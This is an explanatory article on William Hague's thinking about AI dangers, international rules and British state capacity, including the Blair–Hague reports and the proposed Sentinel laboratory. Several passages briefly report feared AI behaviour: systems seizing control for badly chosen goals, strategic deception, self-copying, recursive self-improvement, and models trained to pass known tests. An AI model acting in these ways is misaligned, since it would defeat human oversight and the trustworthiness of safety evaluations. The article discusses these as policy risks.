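# William Hague on the dangers of AI and the capacity of the British state

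## Who is William Hague, and how did he come to write about AI?

William Hague, Lord Hague of Richmond (born 1961), is a British politician who led the Conservative Party from 1997 to 2001 and served as Foreign Secretary from 2010 to 2014. Since 2023 he has argued that advanced artificial intelligence is both a grave danger and Britain's main economic opportunity, and that the British state lacks the means to handle either. He has argued this in columns for The Times, in talks, and in "A New National Purpose", a series of reports with the former Labour prime minister Tony Blair. The Tony Blair Institute (TBI), a think tank founded by Blair, publishes the reports, and its staff drafted most of their text. Hague's own columns and speeches are therefore better evidence of his views than the forewords he signed with Blair, which are in turn better evidence than the body of the reports.

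Hague's argument uses a few technical terms. Foundation models, such as those behind chatbots, are large AI models that are trained on broad data and can be used for many tasks. Compute is the processing power needed to train and run them. In 2023, the Tony Blair Institute reported in *Building Chat GB* that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was using 25 times the British state's entire compute to train a single model. Superintelligence means AI that exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. State capacity is a government's ability to understand a problem, decide what to do and carry out the decision, which depends on its staff, money, equipment and procedures. A government can have plenty of it in one field and very little in another; a foreign ministry, for example, may employ excellent diplomats but nobody who could test a foundation model.

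### Party leader, Foreign Secretary, columnist

Hague entered the House of Commons in 1989 as MP for Richmond in North Yorkshire and became Conservative leader at 36, just after Blair's landslide victory of 1997. The two men debated weekly at prime minister's questions for four years. Hague lost the 2001 election to Blair and resigned as leader. David Cameron brought him back to the front bench in 2005 and made him Foreign Secretary in 2010. Hague gave up that post in July 2014. In 2015 he left the Commons and became a life peer.

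Rishi Sunak succeeded Hague as MP for Richmond and was prime minister when Hague and Blair published their first reports. Hague and Sunak had some interests in common well before that. At a hearing of the Select Committee on International Relations, *UK Foreign Policy in Changed World Conditions* (2018), a peer brought up Sunak's paper on the vulnerability of undersea cables. Hague had already read it and called it "a very good report".

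At the time of that hearing, Hague chaired the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank. *Hague speaks on global security* (Lofthouse, 2025) lists his later positions as columnist for The Times and, from April 2024, chair of the international advisory board of Hakluyt, a firm that advises companies and investors. The Hakluyt post is relevant when weighing his advice on technology and business, though it is not evidence of what shaped that advice.

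Hague has been Chancellor of the University of Oxford since February 2025. The office is largely ceremonial, and the vice-chancellor runs the university. During his chancellorship, Oxford partnered with OpenAI and became the first British university to give students and staff free access to an education version of ChatGPT. The Oxford Blue, a student newspaper, mentions the partnership in its report on a talk by Hague but does not suggest he was involved.

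### The London Conference on Cyberspace

Hague's main attempt to write international rules for a new technology came twelve years before his first report with Blair. In *Security and freedom in the cyber age*, his speech to the Munich Security Conference on 4 February 2011, he offered to host a conference on how states should behave online. Part of his reason was recent cyberattacks on British targets. The month before, a hostile state's intelligence agency had sent three of his staff an email that seemed to come from a British colleague, with code hidden in the attachment. The Foreign Office's systems caught it. Someone had also sent a British defence contractor a malicious file disguised as a report on the Trident nuclear missile. A fake White House email carrying software that steals banking details had got past some of the government's filters.

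The other part was repression. Hague spoke during the uprising in Egypt, whose government had just tried to shut down the internet and the mobile networks, and he counted censorship by states among the threats that any agreement should address. Some thirty international bodies already had cyber security on their agendas, but he found their debate fragmented. He proposed seven principles as a starting point:

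1. Governments should act proportionately in cyberspace and within national and international law.
2. Everyone should have the skills, technology, confidence and opportunity to get online.
3. Users should show tolerance and respect for diversity of language, culture and ideas.
4. Cyberspace should stay open to innovation and to the free flow of ideas, information and expression.
5. Individual privacy needs respect, and intellectual property needs proper protection.
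6. Everyone should work together against online crime.
7. Competition should ensure a fair return on investment in networks, services and content.

Only the first item on this list deals directly with how governments behave, and it is loose. The list doesn't define an attack, forbid any targets or set a penalty for governments that ignore it. Hague wanted norms, meaning shared expectations of behaviour without the force of law.

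China and Russia also wanted norms, but of a different kind. Seven weeks before the conference, their ambassadors to the United Nations, with those of Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, circulated a draft code of conduct for information security. Under the code, set out in Li, Churkin and colleagues (2011), *Letter dated 12 September 2011 from the Permanent Representatives of China*, states would pledge not to use networks for acts of aggression, which Hague could hardly have objected to. But they would also pledge to curb information that "undermines other countries' political, economic and social stability", and the code protected online freedoms only so far as national law allowed. It described policy on the internet as "the sovereign right of States". The code was voluntary, like Hague's principles. The dispute was over whether a government may treat speech as a security threat, and whether governments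 alone should write the rules.

IDSA's *Destination India for Global Conference on Cyberspace 2017*, a briefing from an Indian defence think tank, presents the London conference as a response to this Russian and Chinese campaign. The dates only loosely support that account. Hague made his offer seven months before the code reached the UN, and in Munich he talked about hacking, crime and Egypt. By November, though, the rivalry had become the main theme of the conference. DW's *Cyber summit* (2011) reports that Russia's embassy in London had just published a draft convention that would give each state sovereign control over its own part of cyberspace.

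The conference met on 1 and 2 November 2011 at the Queen Elizabeth II Centre in Westminster. In his summary as chair, *London Conference on Cyberspace* (2011), Hague counted more than 700 participants from 60 countries and over 100 businesses. Speakers included Cameron, the US vice president Joe Biden (by video), the foreign minister of Sweden, Russia's communications minister, Wikipedia's founder Jimmy Wales and the Yemeni activist Atiaf Alwazir. China sent a small delegation that took little part in the open sessions. In a written statement to Parliament, *Tuesday 25th October 2011* (2011), Hague had announced that thirty British companies would exhibit at the conference and that it would help to establish British industry "as a leader in cyberspace".

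In *Foreign Secretary opens the London Conference on Cyberspace*, Hague called for "understood rules of the road" and summed up his position by saying that what is unacceptable offline is also unacceptable online, for governments as much as for individuals. Campaigners asked whether this applied to the British government. Cameron had suggested powers to block social media after the riots in England that summer. DW quoted John Kampfner of Index on Censorship, who complained at one of the sessions that Western governments found free expression expendable once their own stability was in question.

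At the end of the two days, Hague reported in *Foreign Secretary's closing remarks at the London Conference on Cyberspace* that there was "no appetite at this stage" for new legally binding agreements and general support for an existing one, the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. The conference was more divided than this suggests. Russia had stood by its call for a treaty or code, International Business Times reported in *UK says governments internet power grab will fail*. Hague's written summary noted that some delegates had raised problems with the Budapest Convention and that some had mentioned the rival code, but his closing speech left out both points. A British embassy spokeswoman later wrote to the Arms Control Association, for *Cyber Norms Mulled at London Meeting* (2011), that the conference had not decided against a treaty because it was not there to take decisions. Britain and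 the United States generally thought treaties were a bad idea.

Specialists were unimpressed by the conference. *London conference reveals fault lines* (2011) quotes David Fidler, a scholar of international law, who saw "no serious meeting of the minds" among the leading powers. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Arms Control Association that Western countries had held back for fear of a breakdown with Russia and China. Jason Healey, a former White House official, blamed the presence of non-governmental groups, which he said had turned a negotiation into a "town hall-type event". He said a few governments meeting alone could have quickly settled some questions, such as what counts as an act of war online.

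Hague had drawn the opposite lesson, telling the closing session that governments that discuss the internet among themselves risk being "out of touch and out of date the minute we sit down". Healey's complaint has some force, since it is hard to define an armed attack in a meeting of 700 people. But talks among a small group of like-minded governments would have done nothing to resolve the disagreement with Moscow and Beijing.

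That afternoon Hague spoke to reporters of "an unstoppable process", in remarks published as *London Conference on Cyberspace concludes*. The process continued for at least six more years. In Budapest in October 2012, the Chinese delegate put sovereignty first and, according to IDSA, asked whether he was at a human rights conference or a cyber security one. Hague, in *Foreign Secretary speech at the Budapest Conference on Cyberspace*, dismissed a treaty as "cumbersome to agree, hard to enforce and too narrow in its focus". He also announced a British centre to help other countries build their cyber defences, with £2 million a year for the work. Oxford's Martin School hosted the centre, with £500,000 a year for the centre itself over its first two years, according to Silicon UK's *Hague Puts £500k-A-Year Cyber Security Centre In Oxford*.

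The Seoul conference in October 2013 was bigger, with 1,700 delegates from 87 countries, according to the Foreign Office's *Seoul speech by British Foreign Secretary on cyberspace* (2013). It also produced the series' most substantial text, a framework affirming that people's rights offline apply online too. Edward Snowden's disclosures that summer of mass surveillance by American and British agencies made the achievement much less impressive. Hague had left the Foreign Office by the time the Dutch government hosted the fourth conference in April 2015. That conference launched the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, a body of 42 governments, companies and international organisations for sharing know-how, which was still presenting new work plans in December 2025. In New Delhi in 2017, the Indian hosts replaced a planned joint declaration with a less contentious chair's statement, according to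 Global Partners Digital (2017).

The digital rights group Access Now concluded in *A Policy Maker's Guide to the Global Conference on Cyberspace 2017* (2017) that governments had not satisfactorily kept the promises they made at the four conferences before New Delhi. Access Now is a campaigner with its own priorities, but it could point to specific cases, including Britain's Investigatory Powers Act, which gave legal cover to wide surveillance, and Chinese and Russian restrictions on the VPNs people use to get round censorship. China and Russia submitted a revised code to the UN in 2015, with Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan as additional sponsors. Hague's initiative left behind a research centre, a forum for training and advice, and some agreed language on rights, but it did not settle the disagreement over sovereignty.

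### From cyberspace to AI

Hague's approach at the London conference in 2011 resembles his later campaign on AI. He was already presenting a technology as both a threat and a commercial opportunity, casting Britain as the country that brings others together, and worrying that ministers understood too little of what they were discussing. But in 2011 he wanted governments to rely on the expertise of industry and civil society, whereas in his reports with Blair he calls for the state to build its own. Treating the conference as a rehearsal for the AI campaign is an interpretation, because Hague did not make the connection in his 2018 answers on AI to the Lords committee, and it does not appear in reporters' summaries of his Oxford talks of 2025 and 2026.

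Hague also became less confident that openness would win. At the London conference he told governments that they could not stop the free flow of information. In January 2018 he recalled to the Select Committee on International Relations how young Tunisians had coordinated a revolution from their computers, but conceded that states had since learned to use the same tools. He said digital technology was "not a permanent advantage for either side" and that China's control of its own social media could be seen as strengthening its sovereignty.

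Hague made an early statement about AI at the same hearing. Asked about relations with Donald Trump's America, he predicted that Britain would need the alliance more because of AI and quantum computing. He said that even a small lead in those two fields, if it was clear, would bring "an overwhelming advantage" in warfare and cyberspace, and that Western countries could not hope for that lead without the United States. Lord Reid, a former defence secretary, asked whether Britain was strong enough in AI to deserve such a partnership. Hague thought so, and pointed to start-up funding and the technology companies with headquarters in Britain, but did not mention the state's own abilities.

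Later that year he put the point more starkly at a small academic seminar. According to *William Hague*, a blog post by Goldsworthy, who attended, he said that the lead in AI between China and the United States would matter as much as the lead in the atomic bomb had in the 1940s. In both remarks, the danger is that a rival country will develop the technology first, not that people will lose control of it.

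AI became a sustained theme of Hague's writing in 2023. That February he and Blair published *Innovation Can Power the Future of Britain*, on science and technology in general. Their old rivalry was part of the news, and one commentator, in a piece excerpted by the Harvard Kennedy School as *International student mobility must be priority* (2023), remarked that many people had last seen the two together at prime minister's questions. By June they had published a second report, on AI alone. The reason it gave, reproduced in Hague's own list, *Publications*, was that AI was "becoming so urgent and important" that Britain's response to it was more likely than anything else to determine the country's future. OpenAI's releases of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023 seem the most likely reason for the change of focus, though this is an inference from the dates.

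The series continued with *Leading the Biotech Revolution* (January 2024), *The UK's Opportunity to Lead in Next-Wave Robotics* (October 2024) and *Accelerating UK Science in the Age of AI* (February 2025). Reports on biosecurity and quantum technology followed.

By then Hague was treating AI as a problem of government as well as of rivalry between powers. Lofthouse reports that in a lecture at Oxford in April 2025, Hague called it "the greatest ever challenge for the modern state" and argued that states would have to sponsor technology rather than leave it to the free market. He had also grown more wary of depending on the United States. In 2018 he had expected reliance on the United States in AI to grow and advised Britain to manage the relationship well. In early 2026, after returning from the Davos summit, he told Oxford students that the government must invest more and move faster on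 AI, robotics and biotech. The Oxford Blue reported his warning that Britain otherwise risked becoming dependent on China and even more dependent on the United States.

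## What dangers does Hague see in AI, and what international rules does he want?

In 2018, Hague likened the lead in AI to the lead in the atomic bomb, fearing that a rival would get there first. The 2023 report on AI that carried his name also used the nuclear comparison, but to make the point that enemies can agree to limit a technology that endangers them all. Hague has moved between these two ideas ever since, although fear of a rival's lead is a reason to hurry and fear of the technology is a reason to want everyone to slow down.

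### The rules proposed in June 2023

Blair and Hague signed the foreword to their *A New National Purpose* (2023), and Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues (2023) wrote the chapters. The foreword deals only briefly with international rules, proposing that Britain join America and other allies in seeking a UN agreement on "urgent safeguards". China, nuclear weapons and bans come up only in the chapters, which are weaker evidence of Hague's own priorities.

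The chapters list risks ranging from bias in hiring software to new chemical weapons. The largest is that systems smarter than people might seize control to achieve badly chosen goals. Macon-Cooney and colleagues thought many of the leading companies had behaved responsibly so far, but they would not count on this continuing, because competition pushes safety down a company's list of priorities. A company that controlled advanced AI could also become more powerful than the state.

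They wanted Britain to begin by agreeing a short set of principles with every country, "regardless of the status of diplomatic relations". The principles would not be legally enforced. This meant talking to China, as governments already do on climate change. They reasoned that no government wants AI it can't control, and that the Chinese Communist Party wants controllable AI too, though sometimes for very different reasons from Britain's. Their model was the 1955 manifesto in which Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell warned of nuclear war. It is an odd precedent, because it was signed by scientists and philosophers rather than governments, and the first treaty to limit nuclear tests came eight years later, after the Cuban missile crisis.

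An early agreement might cover nuclear weapons. The United States had declared that humans should stay in control of every action critical to a decision on nuclear use, and Britain had made a similar commitment. The two countries would try to bring in all the other nuclear powers.

Binding rules would follow. The chapters call for a UN framework or treaty confined to the most urgent matters, because the UN's own planned Global Digital Compact also took in less pressing ones, such as internet access. Negotiators would deal with AI in research at BSL-4 laboratories, which handle the deadliest pathogens, and with lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Governments would also discuss whether to ban some things outright:

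- AI that can copy itself without human help, as a computer virus does
- strategic deception by AI systems
- the impersonation of real people without their permission
- the use of AI to create biological weapons or deploy nuclear ones
- highly capable agents, meaning systems that act for themselves rather than assist a person

The wording is tentative throughout. Agents "may ultimately prove too dangerous", and Britain should discuss which capabilities "may possibly" need a ban. Bans on some of the listed capabilities would also be very hard to enforce. Strategic deception, for example, is a behaviour that may emerge in training rather than a component an inspector could look for, and finding it takes good tests. Macon-Cooney and colleagues knew this, and argued that regulating AI is a research problem. They hoped that Sentinel, their proposed national laboratory, would do the research and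 become the "brain" of an international regulator like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### Bletchley Park and the interviews of 2023 and 2024

Hague's public statements that autumn focused less on treaties. In a video interview for the bank Citi, *Lord Hague on AI and Government Policy* (17 October 2023), he treated AI's threats and opportunities as a single problem that required "a fundamental remodelling of the state". He gave future competitiveness as the reason.

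Two weeks later Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. In a speech on the summit's aims at Chatham House, the foreign affairs think tank, a speaker described the Blair–Hague report as "comprehensive". The timing reflected what officials expected from the next models. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness told a committee that GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train and that developers would probably spend 10 to 100 times as much on the models of 2024.

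The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023. They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, deliberately or by accident, and agreed to keep working together to identify the risks. The declaration was the kind of loose statement that Macon-Cooney and colleagues wanted as a first step, and it contained no bans or binding commitments. The next day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies on a more practical plan for governments to help test new models before release.

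Hague's piece in The Times that week was about a different danger, AI's potential to foster extremism. Gina Neff, who ran a research centre on technology and democracy at Cambridge, replied in a letter on 2 November. According to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Letter in The Times* (2023), she argued that wiping personal data would not be enough to keep people safe online, which suggests that Hague had put some weight on wiping data. She wanted independent, verified researchers to have access to the platforms' data. Without it, she wrote, regulators were asking companies to "mark their own homework". Her objection applies equally to AI models, and the Blair–Hague report raised the same one against leaving safety to the laboratories.

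Hague came closest to judging the Bletchley summit fourteen months later, in an article with Blair reviewing progress since 2023. They gave Sunak credit for the AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body, but did not mention the Bletchley declaration.

In spring 2024 Hague began a monthly series of interviews for The Times. His first guest, on 28 March, was Sunak, and *William Hague talks to prime minister Rishi Sunak* (2024) lists the "threats and opportunities of AI" among their subjects. On 24 April he talked to Azeem Azhar, an investor and writer on technology. According to *William Hague talks to AI expert Azeem Azhar* (2024), they discussed how technology could be a great equaliser, how to control it, and how the world would be unrecognisable in five years. The episode's title, "Unchecked power ends with bad outcomes", is a quotation from one of the two, though it is not clear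 which. On that view, the danger lies in who holds the technology and whether anyone can restrain them, which is an older political worry than machines escaping control.

### Falling behind and depending on others

By January 2025 Hague was emphasising the danger of delay. In *The New AI Action Plan*, an article for The Times, Blair and Hague (2025) backed a government plan for AI and warned that Britain would "fall far behind" without urgent action. They pointed to China's spending on chips, South Korea's national computing centre and the data centres of G42, an Emirati company. They proposed no international rules and did not mention loss of control. This omission is weak evidence that either man had changed his mind, because the article was written to support a growth plan. Their treatment of agents is stronger evidence. In 2023 their report had raised the possibility that powerful agents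 would be too dangerous to develop. In the 2025 article they quoted a forecast by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that agents might "join the workforce" that year, and offered it as a reason to move faster.

The next month, in *Lord Hague's Chancellor admission speech* (2025), Hague warned the University of Oxford that unlimited digital connection contributes to anxiety and loneliness, especially among the young. He said the new age would turn out well only if people had more scope to enjoy being human "rather than form our relationships with machines". His remedies were personal tuition, college life, and the humanities as a guide to the sciences, all of which a university can provide.

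In spring 2025 Hague sounded doubtful about global rules. Lofthouse reports that his lecture on 28 April listed declining global governance and the decoupling of China and the United States among ten trends. If Reuben College's paraphrase in *The Next Chapter of the History of the World* is accurate, he went further at a college dinner, saying that AI was unlikely to be regulated, so people would have to find ways of dealing with technologies such as lethal autonomous weapons. Two years earlier, the report with his name on it had put those weapons on the agenda for a UN treaty. In June 2025 he backed *Government in the Age of Superintelligence*, a Policy Exchange report by a former Downing Street adviser, de Minckwitz (2025), which again identified the risk as Britain falling behind and the remedy as rebuilding its institutions.

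Hague described the rivalry most clearly on 29 January 2026, in the talk to Oxford students where he also warned about dependence on China and the United States. The Oxford Blue reported that he called China a "totalitarian system" with a high degree of state control over industry, but that he also thought it had a strategy across many fields, including AI, and that President Trump did not appreciate this. Accounts of Hague's own talks in 2025 and 2026 present China as a competitor, whereas chapters of the 2023 report treat it as a negotiating partner.

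Events soon supported the warning about America. In June 2026 the US government shut down Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic that was then the most advanced available. The government cited domestic cybersecurity, but the decision alarmed American allies, according to Memex (2026), a technology blog. In July a House of Commons committee warned that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies" for access, as Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) reports. Hague had presented dependence as a result of investing too little and too slowly. The shutdown showed that dependence also let a foreign government withdraw the technology abruptly, with a single decision.

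Hague returned to loss of control that same June, telling readers of The Times that the key new phrase in politics was "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI systems that design their own successors. According to Robin Ashby, a Liberal Democrat who summarised the column in Lib Dem Voice's *AI and Liberal Democracy*, Hague argued that politics had to catch up and that technology should add to human happiness instead of using humans to serve its own existence. Ashby thought this the right principle, "stated too late and too gently", and wanted inspections and an international system of verification. Hague's name was on a call for an international AI regulator in 2023, so "too late" is unfair. "Too gently" is a better criticism, because the column, at least as Ashby describes it, doesn't propose any rule.

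### Can Britain race and also ask for restraint?

In June 2023 ConservativeHome, a website for Conservative activists, published an article opposing global regulation of AI. It said that Chinese chatbots could not discuss Tiananmen Square and that the Chinese state was using AI to track people by their faces and bodies. It argued that a government with such a different vision of AI would never accept common rules, so any Western pause would let China catch up. Robert Oppenheimer, it said, would not have halted the atomic bomb project for six months to give the Nazis a chance. Yet the article in effect accepted Blair and Hague's domestic programme, telling Sunak to heed them on the government's new AI taskforce and to give it far more money.

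The best reply is that governments can agree on rules because they fear the same thing, even without a shared vision. A peer made this case in the House of Lords on the day of Hague's Oxford talk, in a debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026). No country has an interest in losing control of its weapons or critical infrastructure, and states reached a nuclear treaty in the 1980s and a ban on chemical weapons in the 1990s, in times as turbulent as these. Hague's own failure with cyberspace is a weaker precedent than it looks. Beijing resisted the Western position in 2011 because open networks threatened its control of speech. A rule against AI that escapes its operators would not threaten Beijing's control of speech.

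This answers only part of the objection. Neither side loses an advantage by keeping humans in control of nuclear launches, whereas a ban on highly capable agents would make the leading side give up its lead. The treaties of the 1980s and 1990s also relied on inspectors who could count missiles and visit factories, and software is much easier to hide. ConservativeHome was too pessimistic about agreements that require little sacrifice, but it may well be right about those that would make one side give up a major advantage.

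Macon-Cooney and colleagues had a partial answer to the charge of inconsistency. They wanted the proposed British laboratory to stay close to the frontier in order to understand it, but not to push it further unless safety improved too. If superintelligence seemed likely within two years, the laboratory could "help coordinate a slowing-down". Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) similarly argues that powerful systems now come from both American and Chinese companies, and that Britain can influence how the world governs them through the credibility of its testing, not by competing. Hague has made a tougher version of the argument, in which strength comes before rules. Speaking of Trump's conduct, he told the Oxford students that the consequences of lacking "enough power to uphold international law" were becoming visible, according to Cherwell's *Hague speaks at Oxford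 Politics Society* (2026).

The position is fairly coherent for a country of Britain's size, because Britain is too far behind America and China for its own work on AI to speed up their contest much. But a government that looks to AI companies for economic growth will find it awkward to press for limits on what they may build. The 2023 report also recommended a "relatively less regulated AI ecosystem" to attract start-ups, and said that British AI depended too heavily on one American-owned company, Google DeepMind.

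### How far the proposals had come by December 2026

The nuclear proposal has made the most progress. Highfield's *AI can't be trusted with nuclear weapons* recounts that the United States, Britain and France have each pledged to leave decisions on nuclear weapons to humans, and that an American official publicly called on Russia and China to do the same. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this was a political statement with no inspections to support it. In June 2025 Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* still urged leaders to extend the agreement to every nuclear-armed state, which had been the aim in 2023.

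The UN framework does not exist. When the Security Council met to discuss AI in September 2026, Altman told it that even a 0.1% risk of catastrophe was not "remotely acceptable" (Bryant, 2026, *A.I. policy paralysis at a time of A.I. panic*). In June, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) had found little sign of an AI arms control agreement between Washington and Beijing, and thought that only money and physical limits constrained either the companies or the two powers. In July, Trump told reporters that whoever won the AI race was "probably going to win, period" (quoted in Greminger, 2026, *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*).

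There has also been no international ban on any of the capabilities listed in 2023, though some British politicians now want to go further than that list. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI (UnHerd, 2026). A guest commentary for RUSI, the defence think tank that Hague once chaired, argues that building superintelligence would hand control of the most powerful weapon ever made to the weapon itself.

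Yvette Cooper, the British Foreign Secretary, has also made the nuclear comparison. She wrote in July that the world could not wait for "an AI equivalent of Hiroshima" before agreeing rules, and wanted the United States and China to take part, according to Stan (2026), in *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' without rules*. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) is less hopeful that governments will act before a crisis, and recommends drafting treaties and red lines in advance so that they can be adopted quickly once a crisis has changed governments' minds.

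On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the prime minister, called on nations to "draw a line in the sand": humans must always keep control of AI. He was responding to the prospect of recursive self-improvement, which he called "a dangerous tipping point" and which is missing from the 2023 list of possible bans. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

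1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham hopes to turn these four guardrails into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The first is very close to the principle that Macon-Cooney and colleagues wanted every country to accept, "preserving human intent and authority over AI systems". The rest of the plan is more modest than theirs, because the G20 cannot make binding law and none of the guardrails prohibits a particular kind of system, not even one that builds its own successors. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain can lead through the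 G20, but only with the United States and China on board.

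## What did Hague and Blair want the British state to build?

The two reports that Hague and Blair published in 2023 are mostly about how the British government works, because a state without its own expertise cannot write good rules for AI or benefit much from it. Only a few pages cover international rules.

### The strategic state

The two men introduced their first report with an article in The Times on 22 February 2023. In *Science Is the Single Issue All Our Dreams Depend On*, Hague and Blair (2023) complained that politicians were fighting over small changes to tax and spending during a technological revolution as big as the Industrial Revolution. They wrote that neither the left nor the right would achieve much of what it wanted unless Britain led in science and technology. They backed the report's main ideas but accepted that people could disagree about the details.

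Blair and Hague cited evidence of Britain's decline in their report. Productivity had barely grown for almost 15 years. Technology companies made up less than 5% of the value of Britain's listed companies, against 11% in Germany and almost a third in the United States. Britain had 1.3% of the computing power of the world's top 500 supercomputers, less than Finland or Italy. Foreign companies kept buying its promising AI firms, most recently InstaDeep, which Germany's BioNTech bought for £562 million.

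Hague and Blair put much of the blame on the Treasury. They accused it of "policymaking by accountant", of treating research as a cost to trade off against other costs, and of judging risky experiments by methods designed for roads and hospitals. The Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge used to account for its work in a five-page report every five years, but that report had grown to 2,000 pages. They preferred the example of the Vaccine Taskforce, which bought Britain's Covid vaccines under an exemption from the normal rules granted by ministers. It is a good example but an easy one, because the taskforce had only one thing to buy and the pandemic silenced objections.

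Hague and Blair proposed a "strategic state", a government reorganised around science and technology that would do less than today's but do it better. A new unit of experts, spanning Downing Street and the Cabinet Office, would guide research investment in place of the Treasury's usual tests. Outside specialists could become "executive ministers" without the usual appointment to the House of Lords. Computer Weekly's *Tony Blair and William Hague call for a remade strategic state* called this "a new kind of unelected technocratic minister". Hague and Blair promised that these ministers would answer to Parliament in the normal way, but did not explain how someone with a seat in neither House would do so.

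Hague and Blair wanted more variety in British research, which relies heavily on universities, whereas Germany and the United States also have networks of specialised institutes. They proposed a chain of "Lovelace Disruptive Innovation Laboratories", where scientists and engineers would work together on technologies too immature for the market. They also wanted much more money for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds risky research with unusual freedom from Whitehall.

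An Advanced Procurement Agency would buy early, unproven products and try them out in public services. One of its managers might test an AI system for sorting patients at a single NHS trust, for example, and help spread it if it worked. The agency would control less than 2% of the state's procurement budget and would expect many failures.

Hague and Blair wanted a single national system for health records, a digital ID for every resident, and a law to stop government bodies asking people for information that the state already holds. Blair had already tried to introduce identity cards as prime minister.

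The boldest proposal was for the state to develop its own general-purpose AI systems, at first with a group of British companies, and to set up a public laboratory modelled on OpenAI and DeepMind. The drafters thought Britain might have only a few months to catch up. By 2025 Jakob Mökander, the Tony Blair Institute's director of science and technology policy, thought Britain had only a slim chance of competing with America and China in AI development and that its best hope was to lead in using the technology, according to Computing's *AI scepticism threatens UK's 'superpower' ambitions, says Tony Blair Institute*. The idea of a public laboratory has lasted better because the June report gave the laboratory a different purpose.

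### Why the state should do its own AI research

The June report argues that the state has to supervise AI companies because competitive pressure may lead them to neglect safety, but that it cannot regulate something it "neither understands nor can predict". Most people who understand advanced AI work for a few private laboratories, so a government that relies on their advice is relying on the companies it is meant to supervise. The report concludes that the state needs its own researchers working on the most advanced systems.

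Macon-Cooney and colleagues had decent evidence that official expertise was poor. Government advisers had missed the importance of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, until ChatGPT made headlines. The latest AI strategies from the government, Cambridge University and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, hardly mentioned language models. Consulting more senior professors would not help much either, because neural networks had been out of favour in Britain until a decade earlier and many of those professors had built their careers on other approaches.

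The last step of the argument is the most doubtful. Medicines regulators don't discover drugs, and aviation regulators don't build aircraft. They hire people who understand the products and require companies to hand over test results. Macon-Cooney and colleagues answered that AI has no settled tests to ask for. No theory predicts what a large model will be able to do, and people keep discovering new abilities in existing models. Whoever regulates AI therefore has to invent the tests first, which is what they meant by "regulation is research; research is regulation". This is a convincing case for a public body that studies and tests models, but a much weaker one for a state that trains its own, since training needs far more compute and isn't obviously necessary for supervision.

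### Sentinel

The laboratory they proposed, under the placeholder name Sentinel, had three objectives:

1. Find ways to examine, control and contain advanced AI systems, and work out how to regulate them at the same time. Some tests would stay secret, so that developers could not train future models to pass them.
2. Keep Britain and its partners close to the frontier of AI and advise them on what was coming.
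3. Fund other kinds of AI, especially systems whose workings people can interpret, in case companies put everything into language models because those sell.

Macon-Cooney and colleagues also set four conditions and expected Sentinel to fail unless the government met all of them. Sentinel needed enough money to work at the frontier, and they thought having no laboratory would be better than having one too small to matter globally. It needed the same freedom to hire and spend as ARIA. Its head should be a technical expert, perhaps the leader of a major AI company's laboratory. It also needed tight security to keep dangerous models away from hostile states and to contain the models themselves.

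Companies might at first volunteer the code and other details of their models. Later, international law could make membership compulsory for the largest companies, and governments could refuse to buy powerful models that Sentinel had not tested. Britain would start alone and invite allies to join, without charging them extra or using membership as leverage in other disputes, as the EU had done with its Horizon research programme.

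The report compares Sentinel to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and to the International Atomic Energy Agency. CERN lets countries share the cost of a machine that none would build alone, and it publishes its results. The nuclear agency inspects things that states would often rather keep private. These roles would be hard to combine, because a laboratory that did both would need to let foreign scientists come and go freely while guarding company secrets and dangerous models. Macon-Cooney and colleagues gave Sentinel five years to grow from the first role into the second, which seems very fast for a body that would also need dozens of governments to trust it.

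### The taskforce, the AI Council and the Turing Institute

Sentinel would take time to build, but the government already had the Foundation Model Taskforce, which it had launched in April 2023 and modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce. Macon-Cooney and colleagues wanted its head to report directly to the prime minister and its spending to be exempt from the Treasury's normal business cases, in which researchers have to predict what they will discover. They noted that, unlike the Vaccine Taskforce, it had no single product to buy, so they wanted it to spend its first phase looking for useful problems before choosing a mission.

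They wanted the government to dissolve the AI Council, its panel of outside advisers, and prioritise "meaningful input from leading global tech companies". Staff from AI companies would also spend a year at a time in government, under a code of conduct that limited their influence without being "onerous". These proposals fit poorly with the main argument, that the state needs its own laboratory because companies have a conflict of interest. Replacing the council with those companies would make the problem worse until the laboratory opened. The best defence is that no other source of expertise was available in 2023.

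The proposal most likely to provoke opposition was to wind down the AI work of the Alan Turing Institute, which would keep its research on digital twins, or computer models of real objects and systems. Times Higher Education's *Blair and Hague urge creation new national AI laboratory* explained that universities back the institute and a national research council funds it. Macon-Cooney and colleagues argued that it had failed to keep Britain at the cutting edge and that money was only part of the reason, since Mila, a Canadian institute, and EleutherAI, an online collective, had done important work on small budgets. Nathan Benaich, an AI investor, agreed in Air Street Press' *AI and the Future of Britain* that the institute had failed to deliver, though he is not fully independent, since both reports acknowledge his help.

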